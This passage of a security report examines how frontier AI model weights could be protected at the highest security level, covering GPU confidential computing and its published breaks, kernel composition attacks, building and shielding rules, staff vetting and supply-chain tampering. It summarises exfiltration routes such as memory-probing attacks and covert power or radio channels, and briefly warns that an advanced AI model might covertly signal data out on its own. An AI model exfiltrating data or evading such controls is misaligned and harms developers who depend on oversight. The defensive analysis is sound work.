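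The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, goes further and calls for data to stay encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring access.

The interconnect needs protection too, because a probe on an unencrypted link could collect data passing between accelerators, however well the chips protect their memory. The standard therefore requires hardware encryption on every link between accelerators in an enclave. The accelerators must also verify one another's identities before they exchange data, without relying on the hosts to confirm those identities.

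The accelerator also encrypts its results, whether an answer or a new training checkpoint, before putting them where the host can reach them. When the job ends, an H100 deletes its session keys and wipes its protected memory before the host can access that memory again.

### How close NVIDIA's hardware comes

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's claims for Blackwell and for Hopper, the earlier generation that includes the H100. The table compares Blackwell with the standard.

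| SL5 requirement | Blackwell | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory | The GPU blocks the host, but relies on a confidential virtual machine for setup and keys | Independence from the host's processor |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Protection across larger groups |
| Only signed code runs | The GPU checks the firmware; the virtual machine supplies the programs | A check by the accelerator on every program |
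| Attestation | Yes, for the GPU's identity and firmware | A way to check it without outside services |
| Tamper protection for the chip and its memory | Covers "basic" physical attacks only | Protection against sophisticated ones |

Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's processor. NVIDIA's paper supports this. Confidential computing on either generation requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, features that create confidential virtual machines.

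The dependence is only partial because the barrier is in the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested it on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte range of addresses through which a host normally controls the chip. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 fields, or 0.02 percent, still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what some of them do.

But the virtual machine holds the session keys and can configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't need to break the barrier. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. They cite twelve studies since 2022 that found flaws in these processor features, eight in AMD's and four in Intel's. Updates can fix many such flaws, but a state-level attacker may know of others.

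They also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but much of the information around them was not. A hostile host could follow the progress of commands and possibly reorder, repeat or omit them. The duration of transfers also revealed something about their size. The researchers reported all this to NVIDIA and did not describe recovering any weights. However, the weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed, so the researchers could only infer how that route should work. RAND's SL5 list calls for formal mathematical verification of key hardware, which no outsider can do for a design known mainly through patents and intercepted messages.

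NVIDIA's newer platform, Vera Rubin, has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. VentureBeat reports that a full rack encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, while Blackwell's limit was eight GPUs. NVIDIA says its new network cards can also encrypt GPU-to-GPU traffic between racks. A separate infrastructure processor in each tray isolates control and management functions from the host's software.

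The host's processor still matters. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative credits the rack-wide protected area to the Vera processor's confidential-computing feature. NVIDIA designs Vera itself, so customers no longer have to combine NVIDIA's protections with Intel's or AMD's. That may remove some weaknesses where the two designs meet, but it also puts more trust in one company. The standard requires a GPU to protect its memory even when an attacker controls the processor beside it, and encrypting all the links does not show that a Rubin GPU could do so.

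### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing with Intel's TDX slows inference on an HGX B300, a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The test ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table gives the loss in tokens per second per GPU compared to the same server with confidential computing off.

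| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal. Only two of the fourteen settings lost 2 percent or less, and the average loss was just under 4 percent. At that average, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would give up roughly the output of 4,000 of them, which is a modest loss in exchange for keeping weights out of the host's reach.

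The slowdown has two main causes. Each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU must now be encrypted, so sending many small pieces adds more delay than sending a few large ones. Encryption also reduces how much data can move between the processor and the GPU each second. Attestation normally happens once at startup and doesn't slow down individual answers.

These figures come from a vendor's test of inference only, with one model on one type of server and software that NVIDIA had helped tune for the purpose. Training exchanges much more data among accelerators, often across many racks, so they are a poor guide to its overhead. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" across a rack, but that is a marketing claim and weaker evidence than the B300 measurements. None of these figures includes the overhead of the extra checks in the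 SL5 Standard that current products lack.

### When the attacker can touch the server

NVIDIA's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. One of its stated goals is that a device placed on the link to the GPU, or on the server's memory connections, should not be able to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues also say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is too broad for NVIDIA.

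NVIDIA leaves encryption of the host's memory to the processor's maker, and academic researchers have defeated that encryption with cheap equipment. BadRAM, presented in 2025 by a group that included KU Leuven researchers, showed that tampering with a memory module could defeat AMD's protection, including its attestation. AMD responded with firmware updates. Later that year, some of the same researchers published Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 to get past updated defenses on AMD and Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

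In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Their attack, TEE.fail, used less than $1,000 of equipment to recover secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. The team showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, although they had not broken into the GPU's own memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix.

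The attacks require physical access to a server and usually control of its software, so confidential computing can still help a cloud customer who worries about a remote hacker. But a developer facing a state has to assume that one of its own technicians, or someone at a supplier, might be working for the attacker, so encrypted memory can supplement locked racks and supervised staff but can't replace them.

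An attacker could also forge attestations by extracting a signing key from a server it owns, far from the datacenter. A key service that releases weights to any genuine Intel or AMD machine would then be unsafe. Developers can reduce this risk by accepting requests only from machines they have individually registered, and only over the internal network.

An accelerator's memory is harder to reach than the host's because it is sealed in the same package as the chip, while the host's memory usually comes in separate modules. Gu and colleagues consider probing inside the package technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This favors the design with a single protected area, in which the weights are never readable in the host's memory. The package may not be enough protection at SL5, since an attacker with a billion dollars can afford to destroy many chips while learning to probe them.

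The standard therefore requires tamper protection for the compute cores and memory of accelerators in an enclave, and for the parts that hold keys. The hardware must detect attempts to open or probe it, and may respond by erasing sensitive data. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanisms to each developer's risk assessment. A false alarm, or an attacker who triggers the sensors on purpose, could cause an erasure that interrupts a long training run.

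### Approved operations in a harmful order

An accelerator that runs only signed code can still leak data if an attacker controls how it uses that code. To run a model, it executes a long series of small programs called kernels. One might multiply two tables of numbers, another copy a block of memory, and another prepare a result for export. Software on the host usually decides which kernel runs next and which data it uses.

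If a compromised host could run the copying kernel on the weights and then the export kernel on the copy, the weights would leave as though they were an answer, even though each kernel may be harmless and necessary on its own. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. A signature check wouldn't stop it, because every program involved has a valid signature. On NVIDIA's hardware, the confidential virtual machine keeps the rest of the host from issuing these commands, so the danger arises if someone takes over the virtual machine.

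In Ascend-CC, a research design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024, firmware on the accelerator compares the sequence of tasks it receives with one that the model's owner approved, so a host cannot insert an extra copy or export. The accelerator also controls access to its own memory, so the owner no longer has to trust the host's processor. This is close to what the standard requires. However, the design is for Ascend accelerators, which the Chinese company Huawei makes, and developers that use other chips would need their own suppliers to build something similar.

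A developer can also combine many small kernels into a few large ones, called fused kernels, without a supplier's help, and verify that none of them can leak data alone or in combination. The host then has far fewer kernels to rearrange. A fused kernel might take in an encrypted question, do all the intermediate work and return only an encrypted answer. Engineers often fuse kernels to make models run faster, though seldom on this scale. This approach makes software harder to write, and the developer must verify a kernel again after every change.

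Both methods probably suit inference best, since a finished model repeats nearly the same operations for every token, while training code changes more often. Interpretability research may be the hardest case, because researchers want to look at a model's internal values in ways they have not planned, and an approved operation that exports those values is close to a leak. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether both methods are feasible for all these kinds of work.

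### Why the decisions come before the chip

An update can fix some weaknesses after a chip has left the factory. NVIDIA distributes part of the GPU's firmware with its driver, so it could presumably encrypt more of the exposed command information this way. But an update cannot add an encryption circuit to a link or burn an identity key into silicon. For example, Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, and customers had to wait for Blackwell to get that encryption.

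Features that involve several companies can take even longer. Blackwell supports faster encryption between the processor and the GPU, without the shared buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the processor and any switch between them must support it too, and in August 2025 they still described its use as in the future.

Chipmakers fix a chip's circuits at tapeout, when they send the finished design to be manufactured. Under the standard, developers should therefore give a supplier their requirements while it is still planning the chip's architecture, and write them into the purchase contract. When the chips arrive, the developer should test a sample by checking the attestation, trying to read protected memory from the host and trying to load unsigned firmware. These tests can show that a feature works as specified, but they would probably miss a backdoor added during manufacture.

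The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Hardware security features take years to develop, so suppliers would have to settle their chip designs soon, if they have not done so already. A company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, can decide to include these features itself. Others have to persuade a supplier to give up chip area and engineering time for protections that most of its customers have not asked for. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A developer that buys accelerators without the necessary circuits can add them only by replacing the chips.

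## What must the building keep in and keep out?

The protections inside a chip are weaker against someone who can open the server or record the signals that escape from it. A building can make both harder by keeping people away and blocking the machines' radio and electrical emissions. US intelligence agencies have protected offices that hold secret documents this way for decades, and the SL5 Standard borrows most of its building rules from those agencies.

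### How a SCIF is built

A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that meets Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the US rules for places that hold intelligence material. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details and includes in the perimeter the walls, doors, floor, ceiling and every opening for a pipe or duct.

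The basic wall has three layers of plasterboard on closely spaced studs, with sound-absorbing filling and sealed edges. It mainly stops eavesdropping. Builders add steel mesh or plywood where secret material is kept outside locked containers ("open storage") and the site has no outer layers of security. In its rules for overseas sites, the center relies on these stronger walls to resist forced entry for five minutes. An existing brick or concrete wall can also qualify.

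Ducts with an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 25 by 25 centimeters) generally need steel bars or a grille, and an inspection hatch. The single main entrance has a combination lock, and emergency exits have alarms that stay on day and night.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the material is in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if it is in open storage. The SL5 Standard repeats these two figures but leaves out the center's exception, which allows 15 minutes for open storage at a site with "security in depth". That can mean as little as a fence with a controlled gate. Such a site also doesn't need the stronger wall.

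A datacenter's machines cannot be locked in a safe overnight while they are running, so the building presumably counts as open storage. On the many campuses that have a fence, a developer could therefore follow the government rules with plasterboard walls and guards 15 minutes away. That would be a poor defense against an armed break-in, which is on RAND's list of attacks. Against a state, the stronger wall and the five-minute response make sense with or without a fence.

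### Red Zones and Black Zones

Red Zones house the SL5 Network and are the areas where protected information may be present. Thiergart and colleagues require a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling around each one. A Black Zone, such as a lobby or an office with ordinary internet access, can be in the same building but has no network path to protected information.

The standard is stricter than the SCIF rules in several places, but not on who approves the site.

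| Feature | US SCIF rules | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | As few as possible, non-opening | None, unless a safety code requires one; then non-opening and shielded |
| Entrances | A vestibule where practical | Interlocking doors at every entry and exit |
| Cables leaving the area | Hardened, alarmed conduit for unencrypted traffic | The same conduit for all enclave traffic |
| Approval | A government official | The company's own security chief or site security manager |

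A small chamber, often called a mantrap, has two interlocking doors, and the second stays locked until the first has closed. Sensors check that nobody has followed an authorized person in, and that person has to prove their identity in more than one way.

Red Zones also exclude wireless devices, microphones, cameras and video-conferencing equipment. Staff must connect everything by cable and remove or disable any wireless parts. Because a research office on the SL5 Network is a Red Zone, researchers would have to leave their phones outside and make video calls elsewhere.

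The standard calls for only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. Which parts apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research methods. For example, soundproofing adds little in a noisy machine hall where nobody discusses research, but it may be more useful than radio shielding in a research office.

The government rules for SCIFs may soon become stricter. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's advice to landlords and contractors, describes a 2025 update that requires radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors. But *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property company Cushman & Wakefield, reports that version 1.5.1 still applies and the revision has yet to come. It also reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the compliance plans that contractors had tied to a 2028 deadline.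 The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), published that July, still gave the end of 2028 as the date for all US SCIFs to comply. The later accounts make it doubtful that the shielding rules are already binding, but a developer designing a site now should allow for them.

### Who may go inside

An attacker can get past walls and locks by recruiting someone with a badge, so the standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do. Two authorized people must be present at all times.

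Applicants at every level fill in a background form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

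The law also limits this kind of vetting. A company may use only sources that private employers can lawfully consult, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would let it monitor staff closely enough. They also have not settled what screening would be equivalent for foreign citizens and overseas offices.

Keeping two authorized people present around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees for each separately staffed zone. That is affordable for a datacenter, but the rule is harder to apply to research offices. Read literally, it requires every researcher who works in an office Red Zone to have either a weight custodian's clearance or a constant escort. A company with 1,000 researchers would have to give many of them its highest clearance, although that level is meant to keep the number of trusted people small.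 Version 0.1 does not explain how to avoid this, and a later version may need a separate rule for offices.

### How machines give information away

A changing current in a wire creates an electromagnetic field, part of which can travel away as a radio wave. A processor switches billions of tiny currents in patterns that depend on its work, and the cables and circuit boards around it act as accidental antennas. The processor's power use also varies, which leaves traces on the cables that supply it. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards against such leaks.

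Researchers have shown that graphics processors leak in this way, though most of their results come from much smaller systems than a datacenter:

- Maia and colleagues (2022), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, placed a cheap magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable. They recovered the structure of the network it was running, such as the type and size of its layers, but not the weights.
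- Horvath and colleagues, in *BarraCUDA*, did recover weights. Their target was a small NVIDIA board for embedded devices, and they held a probe close to the chip while recording many runs.
- Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, worked from several meters away and through a wall. They could tell which websites somebody was viewing on a computer with an ordinary graphics card, which is much less information than a set of weights.

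On this evidence, a receiver outside the fence could more realistically collect short secrets than terabytes of weights from thousands of accelerators working at once. In 2016, Genkin and colleagues took seconds to extract a decryption key from a laptop in the next room. A key to an encrypted checkpoint would be valuable to anyone who could also steal the file.

An attacker could also plant software that deliberately transmits data by varying a machine's workload so that its emissions carry a message. The software could repeat the message until a distant receiver picked it up. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might do the same on its own. Developers therefore have a reason to shield their racks even if accidental emissions are harmless.

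Distance is the simplest protection. In open space, every doubling of distance cuts the power of a radio signal to a quarter. US guidance therefore classifies sites by their "inspectable space", the area around the equipment where an eavesdropper could not practically operate or where the owner has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. One class covers sites with less than 20 meters of inspectable space or equivalent shielding, and the next covers 20 to 100 meters. A large campus may have enough inspectable space, but that does not protect it against a receiver that an insider has brought into the building.

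### What 100 decibels means

Engineers measure how much a shield weakens a signal in decibels (dB):

attenuation = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield / power with it)

The standard requires 100 dB of attenuation for racks that process protected models in a weight enclave. Every 10 dB reduces power by a factor of 10, so 100 dB reduces it by a factor of 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. Power is proportional to the square of field strength, so field strength falls by a factor of 100,000.

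In open space, field strength is inversely proportional to distance. A signal that a receiver could just detect at 1 kilometer without a shield would therefore be detectable only at these distances with one:

| Attenuation | Power divided by | Field strength divided by | Detectable at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 10 | 100 m |
| 50 dB | 100,000 | about 316 | about 3 m |
| 100 dB | 10 billion | 100,000 | 1 cm |

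The simple distance rule is inaccurate very close to the source, so the last figure means only that a receiver would have to be almost touching the rack.

The shielding requirement comes from NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994). Thiergart and colleagues summarize it as 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz (GHz). *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) also gives 100 dB as the level up to 10 GHz, but describes separate requirements for low-frequency electric and magnetic fields. Slowly changing magnetic fields are the hardest to block with thin metal, though they also fade quickly with distance.

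An ordinary SCIF falls far short of this level of shielding. According to In Compliance Magazine, the foil between layers of plasterboard in the ICD 705 designs cannot reach the NSA's figures, because that requires metal on all six sides of the room, special doors and filters. The standard therefore calls for shielding at the perimeter of the Red Zone and again around the racks.

### Where a shield leaks

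A sheet of metal blocks radio waves well, but a shielded rack or room needs openings for doors, cables and cooling. A 10 GHz radio wave is 3 centimeters long. By a common rule of thumb, a slot half that length lets the signal through almost as if the metal were absent, and even a 1.5-millimeter slot limits the shielding to about 20 dB. Doors are especially hard to seal because they have long seams and people keep opening them. Springy metal strips around the frame can close the seam, but they bend, wear and collect dirt.

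A honeycomb of narrow metal tubes lets air through but weakens radio waves, which fade rapidly inside a tube too narrow for their wavelength. In an air-filled round tube 1 centimeter wide, this happens to waves below about 17.6 GHz, and a tube about 4 centimeters long weakens a 10 GHz wave by 100 dB.

Optical fiber can run through a similar tube. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so the fiber cannot carry a radio signal out as a copper cable would, although metal in its protective sheath can. Builders have to connect each metal pipe to the shield around the pipe's whole circumference, and fit every power cable with a filter that passes the supply current but blocks higher frequencies.

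These parts need testing after installation as well as in the factory. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Demountable Type* (2011), a US military construction guide, lists separate tests for leaking seams, attenuation and the enclosure in service. An operator would have to repeat such tests throughout a rack's life, because each repair means opening the shield.

### Cooling and power on a larger scale

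SCIF rules suit offices, whose computers need little power or cooling. A 100-megawatt datacenter hall needs about 2.4 cubic meters of cooling water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. At a flow speed of 2 meters per second, that requires a pipe more than 1.2 meters wide going in and another coming out.

Radio waves at these frequencies can travel freely through an opening that size. Dividing the flow among tubes 1 centimeter wide would take about 15,000 tubes in each direction. Radio waves are also about nine times shorter in water than in air, so they can pass through narrower tubes when those are filled with water. But water strongly absorbs the higher frequencies, which engineers could use to their advantage. Air cooling would be worse, since it takes roughly 3,500 times the volume of air to carry the same heat.

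Power is similarly difficult to bring in, because every conductor that crosses the shield needs a filter. At 480 volts, a 100-megawatt datacenter draws about 120,000 amperes, compared with perhaps a few hundred for an office. Supplying the power at 13,800 volts cuts the current to about 4,200 amperes, but the transformers then have to be inside the shield. The SCIF rules also advise bringing electricity in at a single point, while datacenters often have several separate feeds so that one fault cannot shut them down.

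A filter has to let through the supply current, which alternates 60 times a second in the United States, so it also lets through slower changes in demand. Someone watching the supply could probably tell when a large training run started and stopped. If planted software varied demand to send 60 bits per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 8,500 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four seconds. Batteries that keep the site's demand steady could hide much of this variation at the scale of the whole hall.

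Both problems are smaller for a single rack. A 130-kilowatt rack draws about 156 amperes at 480 volts and needs about 3 liters of water per second, which about 20 narrow tubes could carry each way. But a 100-megawatt hall would have nearly 800 of these racks, each with its own door seals, filters and pipes to maintain.

### What the standard leaves undecided

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether shielded racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation. Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015) describes a weaker NSA specification, 73-2A, which requires about 50 dB across most frequencies and can usually be met with foil or conductive textile. Under good conditions, a 50 dB rack inside a 50 dB room would weaken signals leaving the room by roughly 100 dB. That may be enough against a receiver beyond the fence, but it is less likely to be enough against a device hidden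 in the same hall, where only the rack's shield helps.

A developer could calculate the attenuation it needs from the strength of a rack's signals, the distance to the nearest possible receiver and that receiver's sensitivity. However, there is little public research on the strength of signals from current datacenter accelerators, and a state would keep the sensitivity of its receivers secret. The full requirement is a cautious choice until somebody publishes measurements from real racks.

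A second dispute is whether a weight enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. Separate racks are the most flexible, but staff who maintain other machines would work within reach of the weights. A separate room gives the enclave its own door and access list. A separate building could also have its own power and cooling, and the standard does not specify how far Red Zones may share these systems. A separate room is probably the minimum needed to make the two-person rule practical, because guards can control one door more easily than hundreds of rack doors in a shared hall.

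The third dispute is over who decides that a site is secure enough. For a SCIF, a government accrediting official approves the design and the construction security plan before work starts, and the site security manager must report violations to that official within three business days. The SL5 Standard lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager take the official's place. The same person could then both run and certify the site's security, with nobody outside the company to receive reports of violations.

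Government accreditation also draws on knowledge that a company lacks, because government specialists use classified lists of technical threats to decide how much shielding a SCIF needs. ODNI's directive, *ICD 705 SCIFs*, requires agencies to report every SCIF to a central inventory, whereas a company could certify its own site without any public body knowing that it existed.

Civilian standards are not yet a good substitute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that, outside classified settings, current datacenter standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, and staff to a separate project.

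A company's self-certification is easier to trust for requirements that outsiders can easily check. An independent laboratory can measure a shield's attenuation, and an inspector can time the guards' response to an alarm. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the company's vetting would catch an employee recruited by an attacker, or whether its managers would delay a training run to fix a fault in a wall.

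## How can an operator trust bought equipment and withstand sabotage?

A datacenter with thick walls, shielded racks and no outside network still needs many thousands of machines built by other companies. If someone tampered with one of them in a factory or warehouse, the operator's own staff will install it inside the perimeter. IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems as targets alongside computers, and warns that equipment made outside China may also be at risk.

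Stuxnet showed that an air gap does little to stop this kind of sabotage. A planted component doesn't need live instructions if it can act on a timer or respond to something it measures.

### The Gladstone AI investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most alarming public account of these risks. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI security. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, intelligence officers, AI researchers and datacenter builders. They also visited datacenters, including one in November 2024 with a team of former special forces and intelligence staff who looked for ways to attack it.

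The published version replaces many passages with random numbers of asterisks, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. The redactions hide attack methods, the parts attacked and some proposed remedies. Most interviewees are anonymous. Harris and Harris want the government to secure AI research before a crisis, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

Some of their claims have little public support. They write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company, and that Chinese entities fund environmental lawsuits to delay datacenters. Both claims rest largely on unnamed insiders and former officials. Their findings about who makes which component are easier to check, so they deserve more weight.

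### Checking a delivery

NIST (2022) describes tampering as one of the hardest supply-chain problems to detect, because a computer passes through so many hands. It recommends buying machines with a hardware root of trust, and a NIST practice guide shows how to check such machines on arrival. In the usual scheme, the manufacturer signs a record of a machine's parts and firmware, and the customer compares the delivered machine with it. This can expose a change made in transit, but if someone altered the machine in the factory, the record will still match.

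Thiergart and colleagues therefore also call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and at intervals afterwards, with X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests. Nobody can do this for every part of a large site. If an operator inspects a random fraction s of its units and an attacker has tampered with k of them, the chance of examining at least one tampered unit is roughly

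P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10 units among 100,000 have been tampered with, a random sample of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10 percent has about a 65 percent chance. With 1,000 tampered units, even the 1 percent sample is almost certain to include one. Sampling is therefore a better defense against sabotage that requires many faulty units than against a few units that leak keys. It also depends on inspectors recognizing tampering when they see it. Harris and Harris doubt that they would, citing sabotage techniques that they say they cannot describe. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control everything from the mine to the installation, which no AI developer could do.

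### Four items and their makers

**The accelerator.** TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors in leading AI accelerators and packages most of them, joining each processor to its memory and other parts. Harris and Harris estimate that TSMC's Arizona plant could make about 11.5 million H100-class processors a year if it made nothing else. But in April 2025 nearly all the packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so American-made processors would still have had to be sent there for packaging.

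Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters a chip's circuits during manufacture can bypass every other protection on it. A tampered accelerator could leak keys, give wrong results or fail on a signal. X-rays might reveal an extra component in the package but would probably miss a small change among billions of transistors. Buying from a second chip designer doesn't help much if TSMC manufactures for both, and a custom design has the same weakness. The US government's Trusted Foundry program approves chipmakers for sensitive work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest it for "some components", but private companies can use it only when they are working for the government. The accelerator is the hardest of the four items to verify, so the operator also has to limit what a tampered chip could do, for example with the cap on outbound data.

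**The management controller.** Each server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that connects it to the management network. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of the world's BMC chips, according to Harris and Harris. A tampered BMC could shut down its server or interfere with the firmware that starts it. If thousands of servers share the same flaw, an attacker on the management network might stop them all at once.

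Custom development is more realistic for a BMC than for an accelerator because a BMC does far less. Harris and Harris propose a simple replacement chip that outsiders can audit, and firmware from more than one supplier. They note that the BMC is modular in NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems, which should make it easier to replace. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers that develop their own critical components to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so they can maintain the components themselves.

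The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, as the Chinese financial journalist 赵 reported in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026). American transformer factories depend on one domestic producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, for the special steel in the core. China's share of US imports reaches 30 percent in some categories of transformers and switchgear, according to an academic estimate in Rzeczpospolita's *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*.

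The transformer is mostly copper, steel and oil, so the risk of digital tampering lies in the attached electronics, which measure its temperature, run its fans, adjust its voltage and disconnect it during a fault. Tampered electronics could cut the power or let the transformer overheat while reporting normal readings. An operator can open the control cabinet, remove any communication device it doesn't need and fit electronics from a supplier it trusts. This is easier than finding a second supplier for the whole unit during a shortage.

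A tampered cooling controller could stop the pumps or report false temperatures. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says these controllers come from a small group of vendors with opaque supply chains, and names two Chinese companies, Lingyi iTech and Feilong Auto Components, as recent suppliers of liquid-cooling technology to American firms. Engineers can test pumps and pipes fairly easily, so the operator can concentrate on the controller. The operator could write its own simple control program and add hard-wired thermostats that switch equipment directly and that software cannot override.

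### Chinese transformers in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has bought Chinese transformers for its Colossus datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee. In November 2025, Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* published the customs data. An affiliate that manages the site had imported at least eight shipments since October 2024, weighing 2,218 metric tons in all. Some of the transformers could handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. A second report, The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI fortress hides a secret that Trump will hate*, relies on the same data and so doesn't confirm it independently. xAI has also turned to the South Korean manufacturer Hyosung HICO, and did not answer Oligarch Watch's questions.

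The records are good evidence that xAI bought the transformers, but they contain no evidence of tampering. Oligarch Watch suggests a danger by quoting Harris and Harris, who write that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers." Their only support for this is a link to a story by CBN, a Christian television network.

Official statements don't settle the matter. In 2019 US authorities seized a Chinese transformer on its way to a Colorado substation, but their reasons remain classified. In a 2021 report, the Director of National Intelligence called Chinese transformers in the grid "a cyber vulnerability risk", a judgement about what could happen. The most specific public report came in May 2025, when Reuters described undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. A hidden radio would give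 an attacker a way in, but its presence doesn't show that anyone intended to use it for sabotage.

The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an order of August 26, nevertheless lets the Department of Energy block purchases of foreign grid equipment that it judges too risky. According to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), the order covers firmware and remote access as well as hardware, but is not a blanket ban. The department has to publish its rules by December 24.

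The department can also order owners to isolate or replace equipment they have already installed. The National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) questions whether the law allows this when a US company owns the equipment outright. The order applies to transmission lines of 69 kilovolts and above but excludes equipment used only for local distribution. It may therefore cover the main transformers of a large campus but not the smaller ones beside each hall.

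Manufacturers have responded mostly to the order, not to the suspicion of tampering. *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that they want clearer rules because the origin of software and digital parts can be hard to determine. Their US trade association supports the order, according to T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in U.S. Citing 'National Emergency'*, but some of its members may gain from limits on foreign competitors.

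### Why a cheap attack can cause a long stoppage

A hall's power and cooling pass through a small number of large machines, some of them outdoors. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that he could destroy a key component of a datacenter for less than $20,000. They valued the site at $2 billion, and its security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year.

If the owner spreads the $2 billion over five years of use, a six-month stoppage wastes about $200 million, or roughly 10,000 times the cost of the attack. Losing six months in a race with a rival could matter more. The repair-time estimate comes from someone who knew the site, but outsiders cannot check the cost of the attack because the report conceals the method. One of the operators said simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

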